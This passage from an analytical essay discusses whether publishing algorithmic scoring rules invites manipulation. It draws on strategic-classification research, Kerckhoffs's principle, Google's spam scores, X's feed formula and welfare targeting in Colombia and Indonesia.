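The experiment may overstate the value of secrecy, because each challenge lasted only a week. Over several months, participants who hadn't seen the formula could have shared what they learned. The predictions were also weak from the start. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

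People may also misunderstand a rule they have read. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who misjudge how much each input counts. In Kenya, focus groups had trouble with decimals, so researchers rewrote the formulas in whole numbers. Publishing a technically complete rule may therefore inform skilled users much more than everyone else.

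### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant who pays off debts may raise their credit score and also become more likely to repay a loan. Hardt and colleagues would count lending to this person as a mistake if the original score was too low, because they judge every decision by the data from before the person changed anything. Their model suits changes that don't affect the outcome, such as buying books and leaving them unread, but it makes disclosure look worse than it is when people respond by improving.

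Many rules reward both improvement and manipulation. For example, a published grade requirement encourages students both to study and to cheat. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) analyses how people choose between the two. When improvement is easy, people choose it unless they are so close to the cutoff that manipulation is likely to work. When improvement is moderately hard, people far below the cutoff no longer find it worthwhile. When it is very hard, everyone who responds to the rule chooses manipulation. Moving the cutoff changes who chooses each option, but it can't turn one of these patterns into another. To do that, the system's owner would have to make improvement easier or manipulation harder.

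A measure of the harm from disclosing a rule should count only the changes people make that defeat the rule's purpose. If someone reads a moderation policy and deletes an insult before posting, the policy has worked. If such changes counted as evasion, any rule would appear to fail when people obeyed it.

### Secrecy in computer security

Computer security has a much older debate about whether to publish how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Users can replace a stolen key in moments, but replacing a whole design may take years.

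Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this experience to AI. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on obscurity, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps away people who might report it. NIST, the American standards agency, instead chooses encryption methods through competitions in which every candidate's design is public.

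Hall and colleagues point out two ways in which AI differs from other secure systems. Engineers can usually separate a secure system's design from the private data it handles, but a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data. Outsiders therefore can't properly analyse the model from its untrained design alone, and publishing the training data may expose personal information. This means that developers can't simply publish everything except a secret key.

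The other difference comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Publishing how an AI system scores people or content can make it less useful, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this in security. They still see important benefits in disclosing such measures, partly because outsiders need them to check for bias.

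The loan example has no key either. The published cutoff of 69 works only because each extra point costs $20. If points were free, every applicant would reach it. An owner who wants to follow Kerckhoffs's advice should therefore base decisions on things that are hard to fake. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a spam message meant to lead people to a malicious site is of little use to the spammer without the link.

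### The case for keeping spam scores secret

Search Engine Journal's *User Data Is Important In Google Search, Per Liz Reid's DOJ Filing* summarises the best case for secrecy here, which is Reid's warning about leaked spam scores. A spammer would learn more from a particular page's score than from a general guideline.

Keeping the spam scores secret probably does little harm to honest websites. The hidden loan cutoff did harm because many good borrowers had to raise their scores to qualify, whereas most honest websites presumably pass a spam filter without doing anything. Spammers can also change their pages easily, which is another reason for secrecy. But the court order gives the spam scores only to approved competitors, so Google's argument depends on a leak.

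Secrecy hasn't prevented manipulation of search results. Björkegren and colleagues note that companies spend many millions of dollars a year changing their websites to rank higher, although Google keeps its ranking formula secret. Reid predicts that a leak would make this worse, but Search Engine Journal's summary includes no figures on what happened to spam after earlier leaks.

Researchers could use X's publication of its feed formula in 2023 to test whether disclosure increases manipulation. The formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who wanted attention had a reason to seek replies. Researchers would need counts of fake replies from before and after the release, which X is best placed to supply, and would have to separate the effect of the release from that of other changes to the site.

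The clearest measurements come from government programmes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites Camacho and Conover's study of Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who could get benefits, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. It also cites an experiment in Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. Nobody had published a formula in Indonesia, but people could guess why the government was asking and could easily give a different answer.
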